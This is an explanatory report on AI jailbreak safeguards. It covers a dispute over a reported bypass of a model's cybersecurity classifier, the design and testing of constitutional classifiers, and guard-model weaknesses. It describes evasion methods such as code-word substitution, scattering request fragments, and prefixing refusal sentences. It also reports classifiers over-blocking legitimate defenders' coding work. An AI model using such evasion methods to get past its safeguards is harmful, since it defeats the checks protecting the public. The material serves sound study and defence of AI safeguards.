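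A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says a formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that night. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick when he realized the order would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

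### What the Amazon researchers found

The most detailed outside account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the patches.

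Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. This may have been one of the test scripts, since testing a patch often requires trying the attack it should stop. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

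The researchers therefore got nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got elsewhere. But the flaws were so easy to find that the test couldn't show whether the same request would also get Fable 5 to reveal flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Testing that would require code with a flaw that other models miss, and no public account describes such a test.

### The model or a classifier

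"Fable 5 refused" could mean either that the model declined because of its refusal training or that a classifier blocked the request. Anthropic acknowledges that users experience a classifier's block as a refusal by the model.

The evidence suggests that a classifier caused the refusal. Moussouris reports a refusal from Fable 5 but not from Mythos. If Mythos 5 did review the code, the refusal must have come from the safeguards, because the two share the same underlying model. Anthropic also described the case as borderline for its safeguards and responded by training a new classifier.

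This isn't conclusive, because Moussouris doesn't specify the version of Mythos or say outright that it complied. Fable 5 also normally passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8, so the researchers should have received an answer from Opus instead of a refusal. Perhaps they used a setting that blocks requests without passing them on, as Anthropic did in some of its own tests.

If a classifier was responsible, the episode provides little evidence about refusal training, because a separate system judged the text, as with spam filters and Perspective. Fable 5's classifiers check the model's replies as well as users' requests, so they must have let through both the request to fix the code and the patches.

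### Same request or different purpose

One interpretation is that the safeguard mistakenly judged the requests by their wording. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and anyone who compares the patched code with the original can see where the flaw was, so answers to the two requests reveal much the same information. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to find vulnerabilities. If safeguards should judge what an answer enables, as OpenAI's safe-completion training tries to do, they should treat the two requests alike.

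The other interpretation is that the requests differ in purpose, since a repair leaves the code safer and a review may only list its weaknesses. Moussouris argues that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and that helping them is the most valuable thing a model can do for security.

However, an attacker can ask for a repair as easily as for a review. Once attackers know that repair requests succeed, such a request is weaker evidence of the person's purpose, just as innocent words became weaker evidence of legitimate email once spammers added them to their messages.

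It may still be right to allow repairs. If programmers send 100,000 repair requests and attackers send 100, blocking them all would stop 1,000 requests from programmers for every one from an attacker. That is not worthwhile if the attackers would learn only about simple flaws, but it might be if they could learn about serious flaws that no other tool can find.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block, which makes a similar distinction.

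| Task | Anthropic's category | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing simple or already identified flaws | Benign | Allow |
| Finding flaws that other models can find | Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | High-risk dual use | Block |
| Developing exploits | High-risk dual use | Block |
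| Developing ransomware | Prohibited | Block |

By these standards, Fable 5 was right to fix the code and could also have reviewed it with little risk. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The refusal was therefore probably a false positive, and what the researchers got from their second request was not very dangerous.

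Anthropic calls everything the technique produced routine defensive work, but the exploit is harder to justify that way because, according to Anthropic's own list, Fable 5 should not develop exploits. The safeguards failed by that standard, even though much weaker models could have written the same code. Anthropic also published the list after the dispute, when it had an interest in making the bypass look minor.

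The list also shows why a classifier can't judge a request by its wording alone. Someone could ask Fable 5 to fix code that contains a difficult flaw nobody has found. The request would be worded just like a harmless one, but the model would have to do something Anthropic wants to block. A classifier would have to examine the code or the answer to tell the two requests apart.

Two requests are too few to determine what the classifier responded to. That would take a rewording test with many phrasings of both tasks.

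### The government's reasons

Officials mainly worried about what a bypass might expose. Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that it was hard to call a bypass minor if it let people operate a cyberweapon. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, because it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

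An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This is a reasonable reply to the argument that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, since a gap in Fable 5's safeguards might expose abilities that GPT-5.5 lacks. But according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), officials also made the stronger claim that the workaround had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Neither Moussouris's description nor Anthropic's supports that second claim.

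Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. But a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the first call had included no details.

Officials already distrusted Anthropic for other reasons. They had recently objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of having ties to China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that such concerns contributed to the order, although Anthropic said the White House had not raised them in talks about the jailbreak. The severity of the government's response is therefore a poor guide to how serious the bypass was.

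### The security experts' objections

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organized an open letter against the controls. More than 80 security executives and experts signed it on June 14, and the number soon reached about 100. According to Kahn, the signers wrote that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi could perform similar reviews. They thought it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing rapidly.

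The signers know what defenders need, but their letter is weaker evidence about the bypass. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report and that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had. The signers' argument about other models also applies best to the simple flaws described in the report, while officials worried about what else Fable 5 might do.

Export control experts raised a legal objection. They told Reuters that people generally use AI models remotely, which the export regulations don't cover.

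### The demand for safeguards that can't be bypassed

Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also mentioned models that can't be jailbroken as one way to end the dispute, but noted that this might be impossible. The evidence that the government demanded unbreakable guardrails is secondhand. Sacks publicly asked only for a fix to the reported jailbreak.

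No developer could have met such a demand. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling models for this reason would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but many independent experts agree that all current models are vulnerable and that there is no known fix. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* argues that officials should instead ask how severe a breach is and how fast the developer can respond. It also notes that Amodei said in 2023 that a jailbreak could be a matter of "life or death".

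The demand is especially hard to meet in cybersecurity, because repairing a flaw involves finding it. A safeguard that stopped the model from ever revealing a flaw would also have to stop it from fixing code.

The government eventually accepted less than it had sought. Fortune (2026) reported that it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again on June 26 but kept Fable 5 restricted. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. After Anthropic made more changes, the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

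Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that he reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. When Anthropic announced the model's return, it repeated that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

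Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, also began drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale has five levels, from 0 to 4, and combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily others can find it

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest level whatever its other scores. Amazon's bypass would probably get that level if, as Anthropic says, other models could do everything in the report. A jailbreak can also become less serious as other tools improve. This approach measures the harm a jailbreak has been shown to enable, but officials were worried about harm that nobody had yet demonstrated. The draft partly allows for this by letting assessors raise the level if the scores seem to underestimate the risk.

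### What the new classifier blocked

Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Moussouris had predicted that the behavior could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Her first prediction was wrong if blocking the reported technique counts as a fix, but Anthropic admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which confirms her second.

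It is unclear how many other phrasings the classifier catches. Anthropic says the classifier targets the behavior, which suggests that it covers a class of requests, but gives a figure only for the reported technique. The extra false positives don't settle the question, because programmers often ask for code to be fixed, and even a keyword filter for that one phrase would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

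The 99% figure also doesn't measure how well the classifier would work against someone who kept revising a blocked request, a tactic that worked well against the language-model moderators in Alibaba's test. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but doesn't give CAISI's results.

### What it cost programmers

Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier would flag. The only figures come from informal tests that are far too small to establish a rate for ordinary programming. Rentier Digital, a developer's blog, reports that Fable 5 rerouted 69% of the requests in the blog's own test and 9 of 12 in another.

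Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests, and Fable 5 notifies the user of the switch, so users usually get a weaker answer rather than none. Moussouris considered this a serious loss for defenders. She pointed out in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most organizations that need help will never qualify for Mythos access.

Anthropic relaxed the restrictions in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new model can look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect the cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session. Some of that reduction comes from allowing a task that Anthropic used to restrict, so it doesn't show that the classifiers became 60% better at recognizing harmless requests. The change largely removed the inconsistency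 that started the dispute, because Anthropic now permits both reviewing code for flaws and fixing it.

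## Classifiers placed around the model

The classifiers that Anthropic tightened and then relaxed in 2026 separate the filter from the reader, as platform moderation did, so an attacker can again look for something the reader understands but the filter doesn't detect.

### Why refusal training needed help

For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective attacks then known, and tested them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With refusal training alone, the model blocked only 14% of them.

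Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that a novice building such a weapon needs detailed answers to a long series of questions and usually can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. A single answer is therefore of little use, but a jailbreak that works on nearly every question could take the novice through the whole process.

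A separate classifier can specialize in one dangerous subject, and its developer can retrain it without retraining the model. An attack also has to get past both the model's refusal training and the classifier.

### The first generation

Anthropic began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of content to allow, such as explanations of the properties of household chemicals, and content to block, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers for every category. Anthropic translated and paraphrased these, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. It then trained two classifiers on the results and a large set of harmless queries.

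The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it, and can stop it at any token. To make this possible, Sharma and colleagues trained it to predict from each partial answer whether the complete answer would be harmful. The main part of its loss is

*Loss* = sum over all token positions of (error in predicting the complete answer's label from the text so far)

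This check also covers the later part of a reply, which refusal training neglects.

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could break a prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and none found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version cut the success rate of the 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that wasn't statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

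The 10,000 prompts were a static test. In February 2025 Anthropic ran an adaptive one by opening a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week. The 339 participants put in an estimated 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Unlike a real attacker, participants had an automatic grader that told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and they faced classifiers that Anthropic left unchanged all week.

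### Code words between user and model

One method that worked in the public test was replacing the name of a dangerous chemical with a harmless word. Later testers got models to write whole answers this way. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, some had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The output classifier received only the answer, which looked innocent without the request that explained the substitution.

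A user and a chatbot can agree on a code within one conversation to evade a classifier. Algospeak loses readers who don't know the code, but here the only person who has to understand the answer already knows it.

Anthropic had foreseen the problem and trained the input classifier to block requests that set up a code. Attackers got around this by scattering harmless-looking fragments of a request through a longer text for the model to put together, which left each classifier with only part of the evidence.

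Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers made 695,000 attempts to beat a system of this design and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack counted as one if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 attacks worked on all eight questions.

### Reading the question with the answer

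Anthropic described the second generation in January 2026. It replaces the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. If an answer gives advice about food flavorings, the classifier can also see the message that explains what the flavorings stand for. This change made the safeguards 50% more expensive because a larger model had to read every answer.

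To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper check in front. It examines everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier, so that

*Average cost* = (cost of the first check) + (share passed on) × (cost of the second check)

In an intermediate version, the first check used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second check uses 3 units of compute, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.3 units, compared with 3 for running the second check on all traffic. It also matters less if the first check is oversensitive, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

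In the final version, the first check is a probe. It uses activations that the model has to compute anyway, so it costs almost nothing. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and for those exchanges the system combines two scores:

*Final score* = 0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (classifier's score)

Combining a probe with a text classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. The outputs of two text classifiers of different sizes matched each other more closely than the probe's outputs matched either classifier's.

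Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways to stop the probe from reacting to isolated words. They averaged its score over 16 tokens at a time, and they gave most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. Without this weighting, when a harmful answer and a harmless one began with the same innocent sentence, training would have pushed the score for that sentence towards 50%.

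Probes in earlier research often learned the phrasing of their training examples and failed on unfamiliar datasets. This probe did well on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work Anthropic had never used for training. All of those exchanges concerned weapons, though, so the test covered new attackers but not new subjects. On its own, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did.

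### One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Costs are relative to the first.

| Design | Cost of the safeguards | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
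| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

False positives fell by less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The announcement describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate, measured over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues tested had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more often than the two intermediate ones.

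Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system. They took 30 hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability, and no attack got answers to all eight questions. A single vulnerability is too few to give a reliable rate. At the old design's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Combining the three newer designs gives stronger evidence that the newer approach helps. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. Even this comparison is rough, because the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

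The testers were also not the strongest attackers available. Nobody in the reward program found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the program found one, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

People who jailbreak a model may get less accurate answers, because the model has to handle the disguise as well as the question. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right. Under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer, it got 49% and 32.3%. Guessing would give 25%, so the second attack removed most of the model's advantage over chance. Neither attack used code words that make sense only alongside the request, so these figures don't show how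 much that kind of disguise reduces accuracy.

Researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of Pennsylvania had already measured the loss independently. It is hard to grade instructions for a weapon, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems. They then jailbroke the models and calculated

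*Jailbreak tax* = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / (normal accuracy)

They counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so a refusal didn't count as a mistake. By this formula, Claude Opus 4's losses were 34% and 56%. Nikolić and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack, mostly on Llama 3.1 models, and found losses of up to 92% in mathematics. The largest came from attacks in which another model rewrote the request. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance caused very little loss, although both kinds of attack were good at getting past refusals. The loss therefore depends on the method, and an attacker with a choice can look for a method that causes little.

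The accuracy a model loses when jailbroken also shrinks as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Much of the difference came from ciphers, which the stronger models decoded more reliably. Zhu and colleagues work for Anthropic, but their result goes against the company's interest in selling guarded models. They advise developers not to rely on this loss for protection.

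Their averages probably understate somewhat how much performance an attacker would lose by using a jailbreak. For each jailbreak and set of questions, the researchers tried ten ways of prompting the model and reported the best, which they could identify only because they had the answers. Losses were also larger on harder tasks. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12% on a set of biology questions that mainly test recall. In a preliminary test of a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%.

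Classifiers can still force attackers to use methods that make the model less accurate. When Zhu and colleagues tried the jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology requests, Anthropic's latest classifier stopped most of the methods almost every time. Some complex ciphers got through 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

### Universal jailbreaks in every system tested

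Specialists with enough time have so far broken every set of safeguards they have examined. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The jailbroken models' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues' results for the stronger Claude models.

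The effort required has risen, at least for the best-defended systems. The Institute compared two models released six months apart. For the earlier one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method that worked on requests about biological weapons. The later one took more than seven hours and a new method. The comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on these tests at the Institute, puts the time at about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content.

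In a public attack competition, more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Their scores on GPQA accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their safeguards. This is evidence that better language understanding will not by itself make a model hard to evade.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Zhu and colleagues found that the attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the Institute had still found major gaps in every leading model it had tested.

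"No universal jailbreak" and "a universal jailbreak in every system" can both be true because they involve different attackers and different standards. Anthropic counted an attack as universal only if it got detailed answers to every test question. The Institute asks whether an attack works reliably across a range of harmful requests. Its experts also work with the companies whose safeguards they test.

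### From $58 to more than $14,000

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, has tried to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester, using harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these five areas.

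| Model (July 2026) | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The low prices overstate what an expert would have to spend. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one area, so someone with the same experience would usually succeed on the first or second try. Someone without FAR.AI's software could have to spend much more. The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the figures measure difficulty, not market prices.

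The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, because FAR.AI found no working combination whose cost it could measure. Its sample of 1,000 random combinations could have missed some that work. If 0.3% of all such combinations worked, a sample of that size would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. They didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Their automated graders missed about 24% of the successful attacks that people identified, which suggests that the counts for Grok and Gemini are too low. None of this is likely to reverse the ranking, since the gap is between hundreds of successes and none.

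The two systems without a universal jailbreak both come from companies that have spent more than a year building layers of classifiers. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every combination. This fits the view that classifiers help, but FAR.AI tested each system as a whole, so it can't tell how much the classifiers contributed. Newer models aren't always better protected. Grok 4.5 had none of the biological jailbreaks that the expert found in Grok 4.3, but as many or more in the other four areas.

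GPT-5.6 Sol had a clean result, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a later, apparently universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI ran its tests in July, before the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so the results may not hold for either model.

### What a guard model can miss

Many developers use ready-made safeguard classifiers, often called guard models, instead of training their own. These catch most published attacks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, found that nearly every kind of attack they tested was detected by at least one filter. That is a generous standard, since a service would have to run all the filters and accept all their false alarms to match it. The attacks were also already public and had not been adapted to the filters.

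Guard models can learn superficial cues, just as refusal-trained models do. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that in a widely used set of training examples, all 10,651 replies that contained a refusal to a harmful prompt were labeled "unharmful". A guard trained on these examples can lower its loss by treating refusal language as a sign of safety, even though a reply can apologize and then give the dangerous information.

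To test whether guards had learned this, Feng and colleagues added a stock refusal sentence to harmful answers and changed nothing else. WildGuard, which was trained on those examples, originally caught 67.4% of the harmful answers in one test set. With one refusal sentence at the start, it missed more than half of the ones it had caught, or 37.7% of the whole set. Unrelated sentences in the same place changed its classification of fewer than 1%. The effect resembles the padding attack on spam filters.

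Two guards trained on a more varied set of safe replies failed only about 5% of the time, hardly more often than with unrelated sentences. Smaller guards were generally easier to mislead than larger ones from the same family. Feng and colleagues also cut the average failure rate of seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%, without retraining, by suppressing a few internal components linked to the error. All the guards in the study had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the results may not apply to the classifiers that large companies train for themselves.

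Better training data can't solve every problem, because a filter has to use less computation than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can make some harmful prompts impossible for the filter to detect. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which seals a message quickly but takes a fixed amount of computation to open, with no shortcut. The puzzle contains a harmful instruction and is hidden in the apparently random word choices of a normal-looking prompt. The paper constructs a model that can open the puzzle and follow the instruction. If opening the puzzle takes longer than the filter is allowed to run, the filter can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, so blocking suspicious prompts doesn't help.

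Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the theorem shows that some models can't be protected by a filter weaker than the model. It doesn't show that this is true of any model now in use, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They also prove a similar result for filters that check answers, including filters more powerful than the model. That result concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognize, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, rather than answers that are easier to judge, such as a recipe for a known poison.

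A milder version of the gap does exist in practice. Anthropic built its second-generation text classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, and Zhu and colleagues found several ciphers that Opus 4.5 could decode and Haiku 4.5 couldn't. A classifier can still block a message because it looks like a cipher, but this risks blocking harmless puzzles and code. The probe offers another way to address the gap because it reads the guarded model's own activations, which Ball and colleagues' theorems assume the filter can't access.

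### Retraining on new attacks

A developer can respond to a new attack by adding it to the constitution, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers. Anthropic gives the speed of this process as one of the method's main advantages, but its public test didn't measure that speed because the classifiers stayed the same throughout.

In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic had a new classifier ready less than three weeks after the government's order. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, British and American government testers examined several versions of the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic changed the classifiers' design and filters in response. OpenAI fixed two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day, but those flaws let an attacker take over a user's session and were more like ordinary software bugs than reworded requests.

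Developers can also generate the attacks themselves. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models, and that it did so more successfully than human testers. Training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks substantially reduced prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of a model. It isn't clear how much the same training would help with refusals.

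As with Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters, success against a known attack doesn't show that a classifier will stop the next one. No published test of these systems shows how long it takes an attacker to find a new attack that works. Retraining also depends on learning about the attack, and people with a working jailbreak are unlikely to report it. Anthropic suggests investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, since most attackers fail many times before they succeed.

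## Detection by account, network and payment

Rewording a message doesn't change who sent it, which other accounts the sender controls or who gets paid. Email providers, platforms and AI companies all use such evidence, and detection based on it has sometimes been much harder to evade than a text filter.

### Who sent the message

Sender reputation is a record of how a sender has behaved. A mail provider tracks how much spam and how many user complaints each internet address and domain generates, and blocks or delays mail from the worst. Once an address is on a blacklist, rewording the message won't help, so the spammer has to find another address.

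A domain's reputation is of little use if anyone can forge the domain, as the original email system allowed. Three standards now make forgery harder. Under SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against a key the owner has published. DMARC ties these checks to the address the reader sees, and lets the owner ask other providers to reject messages that fail. A spammer can still pass all three with a domain of their own, so receivers still need the domain's reputation to judge whether to trust the sender.

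Spammers adapted to blacklists too. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) attributes their move to botnets (networks of hijacked computers) partly to blacklisting. A hijacked home computer usually has a clean record until it starts sending spam.

### From the message to the bank

Levchenko and colleagues looked for a part of the spam business that would be harder to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam feeds between August and October 2010 and picked out the sites selling drugs, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. They then placed more than 100 orders to find out who took the money and who shipped the goods.

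One message advertising Viagra came from a botnet on October 27. It linked to a domain registered in Russia nine days earlier, with a name server in China and a website in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

Defenders could try to break this chain at any point. Levchenko and colleagues compared the options by what each would cost the seller:

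*Cost of a shutdown* = (cost of a replacement) + (sales lost while finding it)

| Resource | Largest provider's share | What a replacement takes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Almost 40% | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web hosting | Just over 10% | Little money, with thousands of hosts to choose from |
| Bank | Over 60%, and over 95% for the top three | Days or weeks, setup fees and checks on the business |

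A spammer can change a word without anyone's permission, but needs a bank's approval to open a new merchant account. Few banks would knowingly take such customers, and the researchers found no provider that would open an account in less than five days. Sellers also needed the banks because only Visa and Mastercard reached most Western buyers. Over another four months of orders, the researchers found that many sellers had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

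The 95% figure is an estimate. Only 76 orders yielded bank details, and the researchers assumed that all sites in the same sales program used the same bank, an assumption their orders nearly always confirmed. The figure also covers only three kinds of goods, so it leaves out spam that steals passwords, which doesn't need a merchant account.

### When the payments stopped

Brand owners and card networks soon tried closing the accounts. A brand owner would make a test purchase, trace the payment to a bank and complain to the card network, which could fine the bank. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked the effect on 40 sales programs over two years.

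A software company ran the most successful campaign, targeting every program that sold counterfeit software and pursuing each new account the programs opened. A member of a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all such programs had closed. But McCoy and colleagues found two that kept their banks by dropping that company's products, so the company had no grounds for a complaint.

The table shows what happened to the researchers' next order after a program stopped using a merchant account.

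| Next order | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, after complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, after complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but they didn't make drug sales more likely to stop altogether. The pressure on drug sellers was mostly financial. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost the account could lose that money, sometimes more than $1 million. Savage (2013), who worked on both studies, puts a program's profit at about 16% of revenue, so losing the held-back money would erase more than half the profit on those sales.

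Drug sellers responded by hiding what they sold and screening their buyers. In 2010 close to 90% of their card payments carried the correct code for pharmacies, but by the last two months of the study almost 70% carried a false one, such as the code for groceries. Some sellers replaced "Viagra" with the drug's generic name, which American customers might not recognize. Others demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers, and one marketer complained that only about 10% of orders were going through after such a rule. By 2016, payment processors for counterfeiters were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators (McCoy, 2016), so investigators had to disguise their orders.

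Buyers don't always follow a seller to a new payment method. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked records of a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After the service lost access to PayPal and similar processors, customers who had paid that way were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

### Coordinated accounts and known files

Social networks look for accounts that register or behave alike. In 2013 researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers for about $5,000, and built classifiers that found millions of accounts mass-produced in the same way. Just after Twitter acted on the results, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were already suspended when they arrived. Two weeks later the figure was 50%, so the sellers were recovering quickly.

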